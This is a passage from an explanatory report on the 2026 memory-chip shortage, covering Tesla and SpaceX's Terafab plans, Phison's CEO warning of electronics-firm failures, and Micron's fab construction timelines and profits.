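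Musk gave two reasons for building the factory. He thought Tesla would need more chips for robots and self-driving cars than its suppliers could make, and he named TSMC, Samsung and Micron among those suppliers. He also worried about depending on factories abroad, particularly because of the political risks around Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of its chips.

Neither reason had much to do with Tesla's car production in 2026, since Musk expected the constraint to be three or four years away. The company's main supply problem at the time was batteries, according to the Motley Fool's *Tesla (TSLA) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

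### From Austin to Grimes County

Tesla had not included the factory in its plan to spend more than $20 billion in 2026. Its finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said the company had over $44 billion in cash and investments and had talked to banks about further funding. The project then developed quickly, at least on paper:

- **March:** Musk presented Terafab as two fabs in Austin, making one kind of chip for cars and robots and another for use in space. Press estimates put the cost at nearly $25 billion, Construction Dive (2026) reported.
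- **April 7:** Intel joined the project, offering to help design, make and package the chips.
- **June 3:** Commissioners in Grimes County, a rural area northwest of Houston, voted 4–1 for a local tax reduction, according to Texas Border Business' *SpaceX’s Proposed $55 Billion Terafab Project Moves Forward in Texas*.
- **Late June:** Terafab hired Gary Jiang, who had spent 18 years at Intel and run fabs in Arizona, as its manager, as Zafar (2026), in *Musk's Terafab Scores 18 Year Intel Veteran As Foundry Manager*, reported.
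- **August 6:** The state announced a first phase costing more than $16.8 billion and creating 3,000 jobs, with a $30 million grant, in Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026).
- **October 20:** Musk said Terafab aimed for volume production by the third quarter of 2028, but with "big error bars", according to Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026).

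The plan in the tax documents is more cautious than the one in the speeches. The Texas Comptroller's *Recommendation for Approval for Limitation on Taxable Value of Property* (2026) describes up to four phases costing $55–119 billion in total. Construction of the first phase would run from 2026 to 2028 and the second from 2029 to 2031, while the fourth would not begin until 2035. The company would decide after each phase whether to build the next, so only $16.8 billion of the total has been firmly announced.

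The same documents make Musk's production date look tight. They estimate the taxable value of the first phase in one of the two school districts it covers at $2.6 billion in 2028 and $6.6 billion in 2029. Because Texas generally values property as of January 1, these estimates imply that well over half of the buildings and machines by value would arrive during 2028, the year Terafab is supposed to reach volume production. Engineers then have to adjust the machines and get enough working chips from each wafer.

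Intel's role is also less settled than its announcement suggested. Electrek's *Tesla won't really build its own chip fab* (2026) argued that Intel would in effect build the factory for Tesla. But the prospectus for SpaceX's June share sale mentioned only a "general framework" with Tesla and Intel, and left the terms to later agreements.

### How much is a terawatt of chips?

Terafab's stated goal is to make one terawatt of computing power a year, meaning chips that would draw a trillion watts if they all ran at once. That is far more than the whole industry makes today. SpaceX and Tesla say they will eventually need even more, though Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* notes that they have not said when.

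Getting enough memory for a terawatt of chips would be a huge problem in itself. One of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so a terawatt would run about 8.3 million of them. With 13.4 terabytes of HBM each, they would need 112 billion gigabytes. The world produces about 51 billion gigabytes of all kinds of DRAM a year, judging by DRAM makers' revenue and Counterpoint's average price for the third quarter of 2026. Terafab's chips might need less memory per watt than Nvidia's, but even a tenth of the goal would take a large share of the world's supply.

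The best argument for including memory in the Terafab plan is that a factory making only processors would add to the demand for DRAM without adding to the supply.

### Does the plan really include DRAM?

Musk has said from the start that Terafab will make memory, and its website promises logic, memory and packaging under one roof (Hong, 2026, *Everything's bigger in Texas*). But there is little detail about the memory plans. SpaceX's *Project Description*, submitted with its tax application, lists chip design, wafer production, packaging and several other activities without naming memory. It mentions processes in the "sub-2 nanometer" class, a label that chipmakers use for processors. Tom's Hardware expects the first phase to use Intel's 14A process, which is also for processors, and describes the products as AI chips for Tesla's robots and Cybercab and for SpaceX's orbital data centers.

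"Wafer production" could include DRAM, or a later phase could add it. But Intel can't provide the technology, because it stopped making DRAM in the 1980s.

### What a newcomer to DRAM lacks

Companies normally make logic and memory in separate fabs because the processes are very different. A processor needs fast transistors and many layers of wiring, while a DRAM chip needs billions of tall, extremely thin capacitors to hold its data. Putting both in one building saves some transport but requires two production lines and two sets of expertise.

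The machines are the easiest part for Terafab to get. SpaceX and Tesla have approached Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron and Lam Research, which also equip memory fabs, and Musk has spoken to the head of ASML, whose machines print the circuits. Terafab would have to develop or license the full manufacturing process, which these suppliers don't provide. It involves hundreds of steps that established makers have refined over decades. Terafab would also need patent licenses and engineers who have worked on DRAM. Jiang's experience at Intel is more useful for making processors than memory.

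Samsung, SK hynix or Micron could save Terafab years by licensing a process to it or running its memory line. They have little reason to, since they can sell everything they make and the deal would help a large customer stop buying from them.

CXMT is the most successful recent entrant. It was founded in 2016 and started mass production in 2019 using licensed patents from a bankrupt German maker. Even with a lot of support from the Chinese state, it took until 2026 to reach 9% of the market. The DRAM plans of Fujian Jinhua, another Chinese company that started in 2016, stalled after the United States cut off its access to American equipment in 2018. Micron had accused it of stealing technology, but an American judge later acquitted it. If work on Terafab's memory line began in 2026 and it took as long as CXMT to start production, it would produce its first DRAM in about 2029.

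### The case for building it anyway

Supporters can point out that Terafab would start with guaranteed customers. Tesla and SpaceX, which now includes Musk's AI company xAI, already buy a lot of chips. A new DRAM maker usually has to sell an inferior product at a low price while it learns. Terafab could supply its owners instead, and would only have to make memory for less than they would otherwise pay.

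That would not be hard at 2026 prices. Suppose the factory could make DRAM for $0.80 per gigabit, nearly twice the average selling price of $0.42 a year earlier. It would save $1.10 per gigabit compared with the third-quarter average of $1.90, but it would lose $0.38 per gigabit if the price went back to $0.42. The plan therefore depends on memory staying expensive into the 2030s, or on supply being so short that Musk's companies can't buy enough at any price.

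The companies also expect to work faster by designing, making, packaging and testing chips on one site. Engineers could get test chips back sooner and fix mistakes earlier. This speed seems more valuable for Tesla's own processors, which change with every generation, than for DRAM, which follows industry standards.

Money is less of an obstacle than for most newcomers. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June, more than four times the cost of the first phase. However, it reported a $541 million loss in its first quarter as a public company. Musk has built large factories before, and ASML's chief executive described him as "very serious" about this one.

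### Too late for this shortage

Terafab can't relieve the shortage of 2026 or 2027 because it won't be making chips yet. If everything goes to plan, volume production will begin in the second half of 2028, about when IDC expects memory to become easier to get. The first chips will probably be processors, and DRAM would more likely arrive around the end of the decade, when Musk expected Tesla to run short.

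Until then, the project could make the memory market slightly tighter. Terafab will order some of the same kinds of machines that memory makers need for their new fabs, and every AI processor it makes before it has a DRAM line will need memory from another company. Tesla will have to sign contracts with existing memory makers for that supply, as Ford and General Motors do.

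## Phison's warning that smaller electronics firms could fail

In February 2026 Pua Khein-Seng, the chief executive of Phison, agreed on Taiwanese television that some electronics makers would close or drop products that year if they could not get memory. Headline writers turned this into a forecast of mass bankruptcies. By early December many makers had dropped their cheapest products, but no well-known brand seemed to have gone out of business for lack of memory. Pua's estimate of the fall in phone production was much more accurate than research firms' forecasts from the time he spoke.

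### A company that both buys and sells memory

Pua started Phison with four engineering schoolmates in 2000, according to StorageNewsletter's *FMS 2026* (2026). The company designs controllers for SSDs, memory cards, USB drives and the storage chips inside cheap devices. Every SSD contains a controller, a small processor that decides where to put data on the NAND chips and corrects errors when reading it back. Phison has roughly 20% of the SSD controller market and 40% of the automotive storage market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Phison CEO thinks NAND shortages could shut down entire consumer electronics companies*.

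Phison also makes complete SSDs that other companies sell under their own brands, so it has to buy NAND and some DRAM. It has long-term agreements with six NAND suppliers, probably all the large ones, and two DRAM suppliers, according to Borecraft's *Phison revenue growth and NAND flash projections for 2026*. Pua therefore negotiates with the memory makers and hears from the device makers they turn away.

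In the interview he described a meeting in China where phone and car companies pleaded with suppliers for flash memory. He called himself a "memory beggar" and said his customers were getting less than 30% of what they ordered. According to *Phison Electronics* (SEMIVISION, 2026), Phison had trouble finding DRAM even for 800 test servers of its own and had to go straight to the memory makers because distributors had nothing left.

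### From the interview to the headlines

The host, Ningguan Chen, spoke with Pua in Chinese for about an hour on February 13. (Some reports call Pua by the Mandarin form of his name, Pan Chien-cheng.) The YouTube video had no English subtitles, and much of the English coverage relied on a machine translation of a summary that an X user called 駿HaYaO posted the next day.

PC Gamer's *Many consumer electronics manufacturers 'will go bankrupt or exit product lines'* took its headline from the translated summary but said it could not confirm Pua's exact words. Overclock3D's *"Vendors will go bankrupt" Phison CEO warns* then printed the same passage as a direct quotation from Pua.

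The translation has visible mistakes. It dates the failures "from the end of this year to 2026", although 2026 had already begun. It also refers to "tens of millions" of Nvidia's Vera Rubin units, each with 20 terabytes of SSD storage, using about 20% of a year's NAND output. SEMIVISION gives 10 million units, which fits that percentage because they would need 200 exabytes, about a fifth of 2025 output.

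Hollister reports in *The RAM crunch could kill products and even entire companies* that friends of The Verge confirmed parts of the summary but noticed an omission. The host, not Pua, raised the possibility that companies might shut down or discontinue products. Pua mostly agreed, adding that this would happen if they could not get enough memory. Most of the headlines leave out that condition.

Pua's own words were still very gloomy. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that "consumer electronics are finished" and that there would be "a lot of victims" in the second half of 2026. The German technology site heise also reported, in *Phison CEO warns of manufacturer deaths and a long crisis*, that he expected small manufacturers to collapse. Heise had asked a native speaker to check its machine translations.

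Four of his claims are specific enough to test, though the translations disagree on some details:

- **Failures:** In the second half of 2026, many low-margin brands would leave the market and low-end products would disappear, in the version given by Wccftech's *DRAM NAND shortages will extend beyond 2030 warns Phison CEO*.
- **Phones:** Makers would build 200–250 million fewer phones, or 15–20% of world production, according to heise. Tom's Hardware gives a range of 100–250 million.
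- **Prepayment:** One large NAND maker was demanding three years' payment in advance, according to Tom's Hardware. The X summary says this of memory makers in general.
- **Duration:** The shortage would last until 2030 or longer. The X summary attributes this estimate to the memory makers, while heise attributes it to Phison. The difference matters because the makers know their own expansion plans.

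### What Phison gains from a shortage

Phison benefits when its customers fear shortages. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was NT$67.9 billion, up 280% from a year earlier. In January, Pua said large server customers were asking Phison to help them secure supply, which was getting it into the American server market (NewMaxx, 2026, *NAND shortages help Phison to enter US server supply chain*). Phison's inventory, which would gain value if prices rose, grew from NT$35.6 billion at the end of 2025 to about NT$50 billion by early March.

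Pua also warned of bankruptcies during the last glut, when memory was too cheap. T0@st reports in *Phison Boss Wary of NAND Industry Weaknesses* that he said some NAND companies could go bankrupt and argued that further price cuts were not feasible. Customers who believed either warning would have accepted higher prices.

Pua probably believed his warning, even if it helped him. Phison loses customers if small device makers close. Its rival Silicon Motion has the same problem, and TechSoda reports that a senior vice president there has also warned that data centers are leaving phones, PCs and cars short of parts. Phison also acted on its forecast by securing its 2026 supply during a quiet period in mid-2025, and its board approved a loan of $400–500 million to buy more.

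### How a shortage can ruin a small firm

Suppose a company sells 50,000 cheap tablets a year to shops for $80 each, and each tablet contains $10 of memory and earns $12 after all costs. If the price of memory quadruples and nothing else changes, the company loses $18 on each tablet, or $900,000 a year.

The company first has to find someone who will sell to it. In late 2025, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron were reportedly likely to give firm quotes only to long-term partners, according to PC Gamer's *Samsung and other memory manufacturers reportedly leave DDR5 buyers hanging*. By March, about 100 favored buyers could count on supply and more than 190,000 small and medium-sized firms were competing for the rest. These figures come from a Digitimes report covered in Tom's Hardware's *AI memory crunch forces DRAM market into 'hourly pricing' model, report claims*. (The 190,000 are firms under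 pressure, not firms expected to fail.)

If the company does get memory, each tablet costs $30 more to make. If it has already promised shops the old price, it loses $18 on every tablet, or $900,000 over the year. It could charge $110 instead, but like the makers of cheap phones, it would then have to compete with better-known brands. Some small firms faced a much larger increase. Pua said the price of an 8-gigabyte eMMC chip, a simple type of storage used in cheap devices and cars, had risen from $1.50 to $20 in about a year.

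Paying in advance is even harder. According to heise, an SSD brand could previously pay for its NAND chips after it had built and sold the drives. On those terms, the tablet company would have needed little of its own cash to cover its $500,000 annual memory bill. Now the bill is $2 million, and if the supplier wants three years' worth up front, the company needs $6 million, while its annual sales are only $4 million. A business can go bankrupt this way even with plenty of orders. A company that pays in advance also risks memory getting cheaper afterward.

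A small manufacturer may also not have time to arrange the money, since it may need several days to get a loan or persuade a customer to accept a higher price. Digitimes reported that prices had begun to change by the hour, and that a small buyer who did not order and pay at once could get a much higher quote within minutes. These rapid changes probably affect mainly firms that buy without a contract.

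By February, Samsung, which makes its own NAND, had raised the price of its SSDs of up to two terabytes by about 50% in German shops, according to heise. Some drives from Kingston, Lexar and Patriot, which have to buy their NAND, cost three times as much as before.

### Which firms closed or dropped products

Nobody seems to have published a count of electronics firms that closed because of the memory shortage. Small private companies can shut down without news coverage, so the real number is certainly higher than the known number. But a wave of failures as large as the one predicted in February's headlines would probably have included some recognizable companies by December.

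The small firms that made the news were under strain but still operating. *Memory Chip Shortage Pushes Purism to Buy as Few as Five Chips* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that Purism, an American maker of privacy-focused laptops and phones, was buying as few as five memory chips at a time in late November and had turned to eBay. Buying this way can work for a company that builds few devices, but not for one that needs 50,000 chips.

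Small laptop and phone makers that buy from unfamiliar sellers have also had to redesign products and test for fake chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-induced memory shortage is changing how devices are built*. Fairphone, a Dutch maker of repairable phones, said memory now made up 60% of its materials cost.

Higher memory prices also hurt shops. The manager of Videocom Computer, which builds custom PCs in Hong Kong, said in August that business had halved since prices began rising the previous September. The price of 16 gigabytes of memory had risen from HK$300–400 ($38–51) to HK$1,500 ($192), according to ChinaTechNews' *AI keeps consumer prices high in ‘RAMaggedon’ chip crunch* (2026).

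Some companies that blame the memory shortage may have other problems. Flexium, a Taiwanese maker of flexible circuit boards, told investors in May that the shortage had delayed mass production of new products. But Borecraft's *Flexium flexible PCB revenue and earnings 2026* (2026) notes that the company had already postponed its expected recovery twice, starting from the second half of 2025.

Pua's warning was better supported for low-end products, since shipments of phones under $100 had already fallen steeply by the middle of the year. The credit insurer Allianz Trade expects volumes of PCs under $500 and phones under $200 to fall about 20% in 2026, while devices above $800 are mostly unaffected. *Budget smartphone market collapses under the weight of memory shortages* (Killian, 2026) reported a similar forecast of a 22% fall for budget phones.

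Micron's closure of Crucial, which Evertiq's *Phison warns* mentions alongside his warning, fits it less well, because Micron had plenty of memory.

Some smaller firms did well during the shortage. Transcend, a Taiwanese maker of memory modules and SSDs, had built up a stockpile, and its March revenue was 3.8 times that of a year earlier, according to Borecraft's *Transcend chair says memory shortage runs into 2028*. Several other Taiwanese memory companies had record sales in the third quarter, according to SETN's *記憶體爆發期 6家最賺台廠曝光*. These firms were selling memory they had bought or made more cheaply, whereas Purism and Fairphone had to buy memory for their devices.

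Failures could still come later, because a company can survive for months by using up stock, borrowing or selling fewer devices at higher prices. Buyers without reserved supply expect to get only part of the DRAM they have requested for 2027. Pua's warning was also conditional, and most firms seem to have been able to get some memory, though often at painfully high prices.

### The phone estimate

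Whether Pua was right about phones depends on which translation is accurate. IDC's August forecast implied that makers would ship about 210 million fewer phones in 2026 than in 2025, within heise's range of 200–250 million. Its December forecast implies a fall of just under 180 million, which is below that range but within Tom's Hardware's range of 100–250 million.

Either way, Pua's forecast was better than those of professional forecasters such as IDC, whose worst scenario when he spoke was a 5.2% fall in shipments, or about 65 million phones. He may also have been right about the size of the fall but expected it too early, because IDC now expects shipments in 2027 to be more than 300 million below their 2025 level, though memory is not the only cause.

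### The prepayment demand

There is good evidence that sellers wanted to be paid earlier. Digitimes reported that memory makers were increasingly asking for prepayment or cash before confirming an order, and some of Phison's supply agreements involve prepayment.

The claim that a supplier wanted three full years' payment in cash rests mostly on Pua's word. None of the accounts of the interview names the supplier or a customer who paid. heise describes payment in advance "sometimes with three-year framework agreements", which could mean that a customer commits to buying for three years but pays only part of the money at the start. A small firm that couldn't pay for all three years upfront might still be able to afford such a contract.

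### The claim about 2030

A forecast for 2030 can't be tested yet, but Pua's view of NAND already looks doubtful for 2027, when TrendForce expects a surplus. Herbst (2026) reports in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* that others in the trade also expect a shorter shortage, including the head of the module maker Team Group, who thinks supply could catch up in late 2028.

The Digitimes report on hourly pricing raised the possibility that the shortage was partly "illusory". If enough small buyers gave up, demand could fall and tight supply could turn into a surplus. In September Jason Chen, chairman of the computer maker Acer, said memory was tight only at the high end of DDR5 (Lee, 2026, *Chinese memory supply is disruptive to pricing, Acer's Jason Chen says*). He also said some sellers were cutting DDR4 prices because there was too much of it. Pua replied that only Acer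 was not suffering (NOWnews, 2026, *記憶體到底缺不缺？群聯潘董狠酸「只有宏碁不苦」*).

Later prices do not support Chen on DDR4, whose contract price was still setting records in November. Mobius Materials' *Inside the memory supercycle second act* puts the spot price of the benchmark DDR4 chip at $42.08 in late July, and it was about the same in late November. Small firms buying on the spot market had therefore seen no real relief, although spot prices had stopped climbing.

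Pua's prediction for NAND has a much earlier date. In November he said AI demand would surge again after the Lunar New Year in February 2027 and make NAND scarcer, according to *Phison locks in 70% of its 2027 NAND supply* (Han, 2026). Phison had already secured more than 70% of the supply it wanted for that year. Its shares rose by the daily limit after it gave investors this outlook, but one broker downgraded them because NAND prices were rising more slowly and the PC market was weak, according to SETN's *搶占AI生態系大餅！「這記憶體大廠」業務暴增88%*. If TrendForce is right about a surplus, Phison could be left with a lot of expensive NAND.

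## Micron's $200 billion expansion and the time a new factory takes

In early 2026, Micron planned to spend about $200 billion in the United States. In July, it raised the figure to more than $250 billion. Little of this money will produce chips before the second half of 2027. A new fab takes about four years to build and equip after the maker has its permits, so most of the money that memory companies committed in 2026 will add supply in 2028 or later. The shortage is making these companies extremely profitable, which gives them a reason to expand slowly, but Micron seems to be adding DRAM capacity about as fast as it can.

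### What the $200 billion pays for

Micron announced the $200 billion plan in June 2025. It set aside $150 billion for manufacturing and $50 billion for research and development, according to IBS Electronics' *Micron Increases U.S. Investment to $150B for Memory Chip Production* (2025). The total was $30 billion more than its previous plan. The manufacturing projects come from Department of Commerce's *President Trump Secures $200B Investment from Micron Technology for Memory Chip Manufacturing*:

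- two fabs in Boise, Idaho, for advanced DRAM
- up to four fabs in Clay, New York, also for DRAM
- new equipment for the fab in Manassas, Virginia, which is taking over some production of older memory from Taiwan
- packaging lines for HBM

Manufacturing Dive (2026) puts the cost of the New York campus at $100 billion. If the $150 billion includes all of that, about $50 billion is left for everything else on the list.

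The government promised Micron up to $6.165 billion in grants in December 2024 and up to $275 million more with the larger plan. Together, the grants equal about 3% of the $200 billion. The government pays them as construction reaches agreed milestones. A federal tax credit for chip factories, which Congress raised from 25% to 35% in 2025, is probably worth much more. For example, the credit on a $20 billion fab would be $7 billion, more than all of Micron's grants.

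Under the larger plan from July, Micron will spend $250 billion through 2035 (Reuters, *Micron boosts U.S. investment plan again, commits $250 billion through 2035*, 2026). The average of about $26 billion a year is close to what the company spent on plants and equipment worldwide in its 2026 fiscal year, which ended in August. Micron also promised up to $3 billion for American suppliers. Reuters counted this as part of the plan, but a Micron spokesperson told Manufacturing Dive that it was separate. In August, Micron announced a $10 billion research lab in Boise (Jackson, *Micron announces plan to invest $10 billion for new research lab*, 2026). The company will break ground in 2027 and spend the money over ten years.

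Micron wants to make 40% of its DRAM in the United States eventually. When it announced the $200 billion plan, the whole industry made its most advanced DRAM overseas.

### When each site will start

Micron's expansion in Asia is separate from its American plan. The table covers both, using the latest dates from Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) and Micron's June 2026 earnings call.

| Site | Product | Start |
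|---|---|---|
| Manassas, Virginia | DDR4 | production began in May 2026 |
| Singapore | HBM packaging | first half of 2027 |
| Tongluo, Taiwan | DRAM | shipments in mid-2027 |
| Boise, Idaho, first fab | DRAM | first wafers in mid-2027 |
| Hiroshima, Japan | DRAM | second half of 2028 |
| Singapore | NAND | second half of 2028 |
| Boise, Idaho, second fab | DRAM | late 2028 |
| Clay, New York, first fab | DRAM | 2030 |

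Several of these dates are earlier than Micron previously planned. In September 2025, Micron expected the first Idaho wafers in the second half of 2027, and it had only begun designing the second Idaho fab. Tongluo is about three months ahead of Micron's earlier plan.

The dates in the table mark different milestones. Micron expects to ship products from Tongluo in meaningful numbers by mid-2027. It expects finished wafers from the first Idaho fab at about the same time, but it must then cut them up, package the chips and get customers to approve them. Tongluo will therefore probably help buyers several months before Idaho does.

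The Hiroshima date looks optimistic. Micron plans to start moving machines into the new cleanroom in the second half of 2028, according to Evertiq's *Micron breaks ground on new cleanroom at Hiroshima facility* (2026). To produce anything in that same half-year, Micron would have to install the machines very early in it, and the output would probably be a few test wafers.

### From permits to full output

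The early stages of Micron's first New York fab took more than three years. The company announced the site in October 2022, was still working on the environmental studies in September 2025, and broke ground in January 2026. Part of that time may reflect Micron's own priorities, since its second Idaho fab, which it announced later, is now due to start before the New York one.

Construction crews prepared the ground, then poured the first concrete on July 9, 2026. Micron (2026) said this was more than a quarter ahead of its original plan. The first wafers are still not due until 2030.

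The next stage is constructing the building and its cleanroom. The floor must be very stiff because slight vibrations can spoil the printing of a circuit. The cleanroom needs filters that constantly replace the air, and pipes for very pure water and dozens of gases and chemicals. Micron broke ground at Hiroshima by early July 2026, so if it moves in the first machines in the second half of 2028, this stage will take two to two and a half years.

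After that, engineers install the machines, connect them and adjust them until they work together. Micron's Tongluo site gives an idea of how long this takes, because it already had a building when Micron bought it in the first half of 2026. Micron expects meaningful shipments a little over a year after the purchase.

Trial wafers account for a good part of that year. A DDR5 wafer takes at least four months to become a finished product, judging by TrendForce's figures for DDR5 and HBM. If the first wafers contain too many bad chips, engineers may have to wait months to learn whether a fix worked. Customers then test samples in their own products before they place large orders. In Virginia, Micron allowed about seven months from the start of production to customer approval. Carmakers, which test more thoroughly than most customers, are among the main buyers of the chips made there.

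| Stage | Approximate time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plans and permits | more than 3 years | New York |
| Preparing the site | 6 months | New York |
| Building and cleanroom | 2 to 2.5 years | Hiroshima |
| Machines, trial wafers and approval | a little over 1 year | Tongluo |

Excluding permits, these stages take about four years in total. Counting from January 2026, the New York factory would be ready in early 2030, which matches Micron's date.

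Even then, the fab will be far from full output. Makers usually install machines in batches, partly to spread the cost and partly because the cleanroom opens in sections. Reaching full output can easily take another year or more. The first Idaho fab will probably sell few chips before the end of 2027 and may not reach full output until 2029.

Money can shorten some of these stages but not all. On the June call, Sanjay Mehrotra, Micron's chief executive, blamed slow construction on long lead times, permits, the need for more electricity infrastructure and a shortage of skilled workers. Several companies are building fabs at once and competing for the same electricians, pipefitters and machines.

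Micron does not expect the industry's DRAM shipments to grow faster even after the first new fabs open. It forecast that shipments, measured in bits, would grow 20–25% in 2026 and slightly over 20% in both 2027 and 2028. At 22% a year, makers would ship about 49% more DRAM in 2028 than in 2026, but data centers are likely to take much of the increase.

### Faster ways to make more memory

Chipmakers can get more memory from an existing fab by switching to a denser manufacturing process. If a new process fits 30% more bits on each wafer and a company moves half its wafers to it, total output rises by 15% without a new building. Micron expects 1-gamma, its current DRAM process, to become the highest-volume process in its history. It plans to begin volume production on the next process in the second half of 2027, and has signed a multiyear supply agreement with ASML for the machines that print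 the finest circuits.

This method is becoming less effective. Mehrotra said that each new process is more complicated than the last and adds fewer bits. More complicated processes also tend to need more machines, and so more cleanroom space, for the same number of wafers. A maker that upgrades a full fab may have to produce fewer wafers, which cancels some of the gain.

Micron has had limited room to increase its DRAM shipments. Between March and May 2026, when buyers were desperate for DRAM, it shipped only a few percent more bits than in the previous three months. Between June and August, its DRAM shipments grew by around 5% and its NAND shipments by about 10%.

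A maker can also convert a production line to another product. Samsung and SK hynix moved some flexible capacity from HBM to server DDR5 for part of 2026. Micron says several makers have also switched cleanroom space from NAND to DRAM, and lists this among the reasons NAND supply is growing slowly. A conversion gives buyers of one product more supply by leaving less for buyers of the other, and it takes longer when the two products need different machines.

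Buying an existing building saves the most time. The existing Tongluo cleanroom measures 300,000 square feet, about the same as the first phase at Hiroshima. Micron took over Tongluo only a few months before breaking ground in Japan, but it should be shipping from Taiwan more than a year before Hiroshima produces anything. Micron has also begun a second cleanroom of similar size at Tongluo, which will have to go through the usual stages.

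However, few suitable buildings are for sale. A DRAM maker needs a large cleanroom with enough power, water and floor strength, and an owner willing to sell it. If the factory already makes other chips, buying it can reduce their supply.

### The Korean makers' new fabs

Samsung and SK hynix had their own large projects under way when the shortage began. The table gives the schedules they had announced by January 2026.

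| Maker | Site | Main purpose | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | M15X, Cheongju | HBM and other DRAM | cleanroom opened in October 2025 |
| SK hynix | First Yongin fab | HBM and other DRAM | opening in February 2027 |
| Samsung | P5, Pyeongtaek | memory for AI and general use | operation in 2028 |

In April 2024, SK hynix decided to build M15X, and it opened the cleanroom about a year and a half later. This is faster than Micron's schedule for Hiroshima and helps explain why SK hynix could add some capacity during 2026. In January 2026, SK hynix also moved the opening of its first Yongin fab from May 2027 to February 2027.

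Samsung paused work on its P5 factory in early 2024, when the market was still weak after the slump, and decided to resume in November 2025. Without the pause, P5 would have been much closer to opening in 2026. It is hard to say how much memory it would have been making by then, because installing the machines and running trial production would still have taken a long time.

Micron went ahead with its first Idaho fab, which it announced in September 2022 as the memory market was collapsing. It is due to be the first of Micron's new American fabs to open, nearly five years after the announcement. The DRAM fabs due to open in early or mid-2027 were therefore planned before the shortage. Decisions made in 2026 will have little effect on supply until 2028, except where makers buy existing buildings or make better use of the fabs they already have.

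### The makers' profits

Micron's revenue rose from $37.4 billion in fiscal 2025 to $133.2 billion in fiscal 2026. Its operating profit, or profit before interest and tax, rose from $9.8 billion to $99.3 billion, according to 박 (2026) in *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*. Operating profit was about 75% of revenue for the year and 81% from June to August.

Micron earned about $85 billion after tax in the year. Its net profit over the previous 17 years totaled about $52 billion, including four years of losses. The most recent loss was $5.8 billion in fiscal 2023.

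Most of the increase came from prices. The next table shows Micron's quarter-to-quarter changes, based on the June call and Evertiq.

| | March–May 2026 | June–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM price | up slightly over 60% | up 16–19% |
| DRAM bits shipped | up a few percent | up around 5% |
| NAND price | up about 85% | up about 30% |
| NAND bits shipped | up around 5% | up about 10% |

Samsung and SK hynix sell more memory than Micron. Applying their market shares to world revenue for the third quarter of 2026 gives these estimates:

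| Maker | DRAM revenue | NAND revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | $73 billion | $28 billion | $101 billion |
| SK hynix | $55 billion | $18 billion | $73 billion |
| Micron | $40 billion | $14 billion | $54 billion |

The total for Micron matches the $54.2 billion it reported for June to August, so the method seems to work reasonably well. The two Korean companies' profits depend on their own costs and product mix. For example, at an operating margin of 70%, well below Micron's, Samsung would earn about $71 billion from memory in that quarter and SK hynix about $51 billion.

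Micron is spending a fairly small part of this money on new capacity. In March it expected capital spending of more than $25 billion in fiscal 2026 and at least $10 billion more than that in fiscal 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026). By June it expected to spend about $27 billion in fiscal 2026, or 20% of the year's revenue. Micron subtracts expected government support from these figures, so the projects cost somewhat more. In the March–May quarter it also used $4.4 billion to pay off debt, and it ended the quarter with $30.2 billion in cash and investments.

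### Why a maker might hold back

With so much money available, buyers may reasonably ask whether memory makers are keeping supply low on purpose. Makers could do this without an agreement, and one that decides alone to build slowly is normally within the law. Agreeing to limit supply would be illegal in the United States and many other countries, and DRAM makers have been punished for fixing prices before.

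A memory maker can have a strong incentive to build slowly. Suppose a maker with a fifth of the DRAM market raises its output by 10%, which increases world supply by 2%. If a 10% higher price reduces purchases by only about 1%, the extra supply lowers the market price by about 18%. The maker then sells 10% more chips at 82% of the old price, and its revenue falls by about 10%.

That calculation fits a few months of severe shortage better than the lifetime of a fab, because buyers have more time to respond to prices over several years. If a 10% higher price reduces purchases by about 5%, the same expansion lowers the price by only 4% and raises the maker's revenue by about 6%. The maker's rivals are also building, so if it waits, it could lose customers to them and face lower prices anyway.

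Mochizuki described a growing view in the industry that AI demand could weaken or even end memory's cycle of boom and bust. Micron is not relying completely on that view. In June and again in July, it promised to stay "disciplined" and adjust its supply plans to market conditions. This means it could build a fab's shell and then delay the machines, which are usually the most expensive part. The $250 billion plan, especially the later New York fabs, is therefore much less certain than a fab already under construction.

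Micron is also using the shortage to protect itself from the next glut. By late September it had signed 26 long-term agreements, up from 16 in June, and it expected them to bring in more than 35% of its revenue through 2030. Customers have to pay for the agreed amount even if they don't take it. Their financial commitments total $32 billion, mostly cash deposits, which Micron said in June it would return later in the contracts.

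The largest agreements set a minimum and a maximum price. The maximum for existing products is the market price in the second quarter of 2026, when DRAM cost about three times as much as in late 2025. At the minimum price, Micron would still have a higher gross margin than in the best quarter of any earlier boom. Customers may therefore pay far more than the market price if there is another glut.

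These contracts could encourage Micron to build, but they also leave it with less to lose if the shortage ends early. Mehrotra said the agreements benefit both sides and pointed out that many of the first 16 were with smaller customers in the car industry. But that same month, American carmakers, retailers and electronics companies had appealed to the US government for help.

### Signs of restraint in DRAM and NAND

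Micron is probably not limiting its DRAM supply deliberately, since it is paying to speed up its projects. It has brought forward the first Idaho fab and Tongluo, bought a ready-made building and raised its spending plans repeatedly. In the autumn it increased the fiscal 2027 budget again, mainly for cleanrooms that will open from late 2028. It has also slightly raised its forecast for industry-wide DRAM growth in 2026, which was about 20% in December 2025.

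The evidence that a lack of cleanroom space is slowing Micron's growth comes partly from its own executives, who have an interest in telling customers that the shortage will last. But TrendForce also found that Micron was short of cleanroom space, and SK hynix and Samsung have been trying to open new space too. DRAM margins are so high that leaving working machines idle would be very expensive for any of the three companies.

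The case that makers are deliberately limiting supply is stronger for NAND. In January 2026, TrendForce described NAND makers as limiting capacity and putting profit first. Some makers gave cleanroom space to DRAM, which was more profitable, instead of using it to make more NAND. But this restraint seems to have weakened as prices rose, since TrendForce expects NAND makers to ship 25–30% more bits in 2027.

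The cuts and delays that followed the last slump probably limited DRAM supply in 2026 more than anything manufacturers decided later. Micron's losses from that period also help explain why it now wants deposits and minimum prices.

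## Chinese memory makers

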